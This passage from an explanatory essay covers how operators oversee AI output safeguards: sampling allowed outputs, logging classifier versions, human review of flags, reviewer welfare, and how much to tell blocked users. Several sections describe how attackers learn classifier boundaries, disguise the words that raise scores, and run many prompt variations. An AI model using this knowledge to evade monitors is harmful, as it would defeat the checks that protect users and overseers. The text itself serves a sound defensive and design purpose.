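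The operator therefore has to read a random sample of allowed outputs too. Even if a sample of 3,000 contains nothing harmful, a million allowed outputs could include as many as 1,000 harmful ones. The operator can check more outputs by running a different reviewer over a larger sample and having people read whatever it flags. It can also feed known harmful outputs to a test copy of the system and count how many get through. But the other reviewer may miss the same things, and the known examples only cover harms somebody has already thought of. Sampling also means reading innocent people's conversations, so the operator should remove names first and tell users that it samples conversations.

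To correct a mistake, the operator has to know which version of the safeguards caused it. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on its own apps and platform on August 6, and later on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services. For a while, the same question could get an answer from Fable on one service and trigger a fallback on another. The log should record the service and the classifier version as well as the rule.

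A public record of changes helps outsiders check decisions. When Anthropic made the hidden safeguard visible, it listed the affected sections in the system card's changelog but replaced most of the original description. Keeping the old wording beside the new would let readers judge a decision made on June 10 by the rule in force that day.

### The people who check flags

Anthropic argues in its September announcement that people are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, even as automated review improves. People are most useful when the decision depends on something outside the output, such as whether a tenant and a landlord are already in court. An operator should also have a person decide whether to close an account permanently or call the police, because mistakes in those decisions are hard to undo.

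The reviewer should start with the flagged output and see more only if the decision requires it. Judging the note to the neighbour requires the rest of the conversation, but not the medical questions the user asked last month.

Trained people still disagree, as Nvidia's annotators did about a quarter of the time. Suppose each person gets a yes-or-no decision right 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two people would then agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of outputs, and a majority of three would be right about 94% of the time. The real gain from a third opinion is likely to be smaller, because people tend to make the same mistakes on ambiguous outputs. Extra opinions are worth the effort for serious cases and appeals.

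Reviewing harmful content can also harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American content moderators that the job had damaged their mental health. AI companies need people for similar tasks. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and its contracts with those platforms include wellness standards.

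Automation reduces how much disturbing material reviewers see, but it can make each hour of review worse. When software settles the easy cases, reviewers are left with the most ambiguous and often the most upsetting ones. An operator can blur images until a reviewer chooses to look, limit the hours spent on violent or sexual material, and let reviewers opt out of particular subjects without losing pay.

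### How much to tell a blocked user

Honest users need to know why the system blocked an output so they can fix the problem or appeal, but attackers can use the same explanation to improve their next attempt. The best compromise is usually to name the rule and the way to appeal, but not the score, the threshold or the words that raised suspicion. For example, an honest user who reads "This reply contains a private person's home address" knows what to remove. If the message added that the words "Mill Lane" had pushed the score to 0.83, an attacker would know which words to disguise.

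Vague messages give less protection than they seem to, because an attacker who makes enough attempts can work out roughly where the boundary lies from the blocks alone. Limiting attempts is therefore more effective than hiding the reason.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company bills for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, 500 variations of a 500-token prompt would cost $2.50, so the charge can only deter attackers who work on a much larger scale. Detecting the 500 variations and pausing the account would disrupt the attack more than the charge would. Honest users also pay when the classifier is wrong, but Anthropic limits this by charging only in the categories where it says false positives are rarest.

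Anthropic is also working on using "account trust signals" on its Opus models. This could mean fewer mistaken blocks for users with long harmless records, but it would make their accounts more valuable to thieves.

Sometimes the operator should withhold part of the explanation. If it has reported a planned attack to the police, telling the user so could put the intended victim in more danger. The system can still say plainly that it won't write the message, without mentioning the report.
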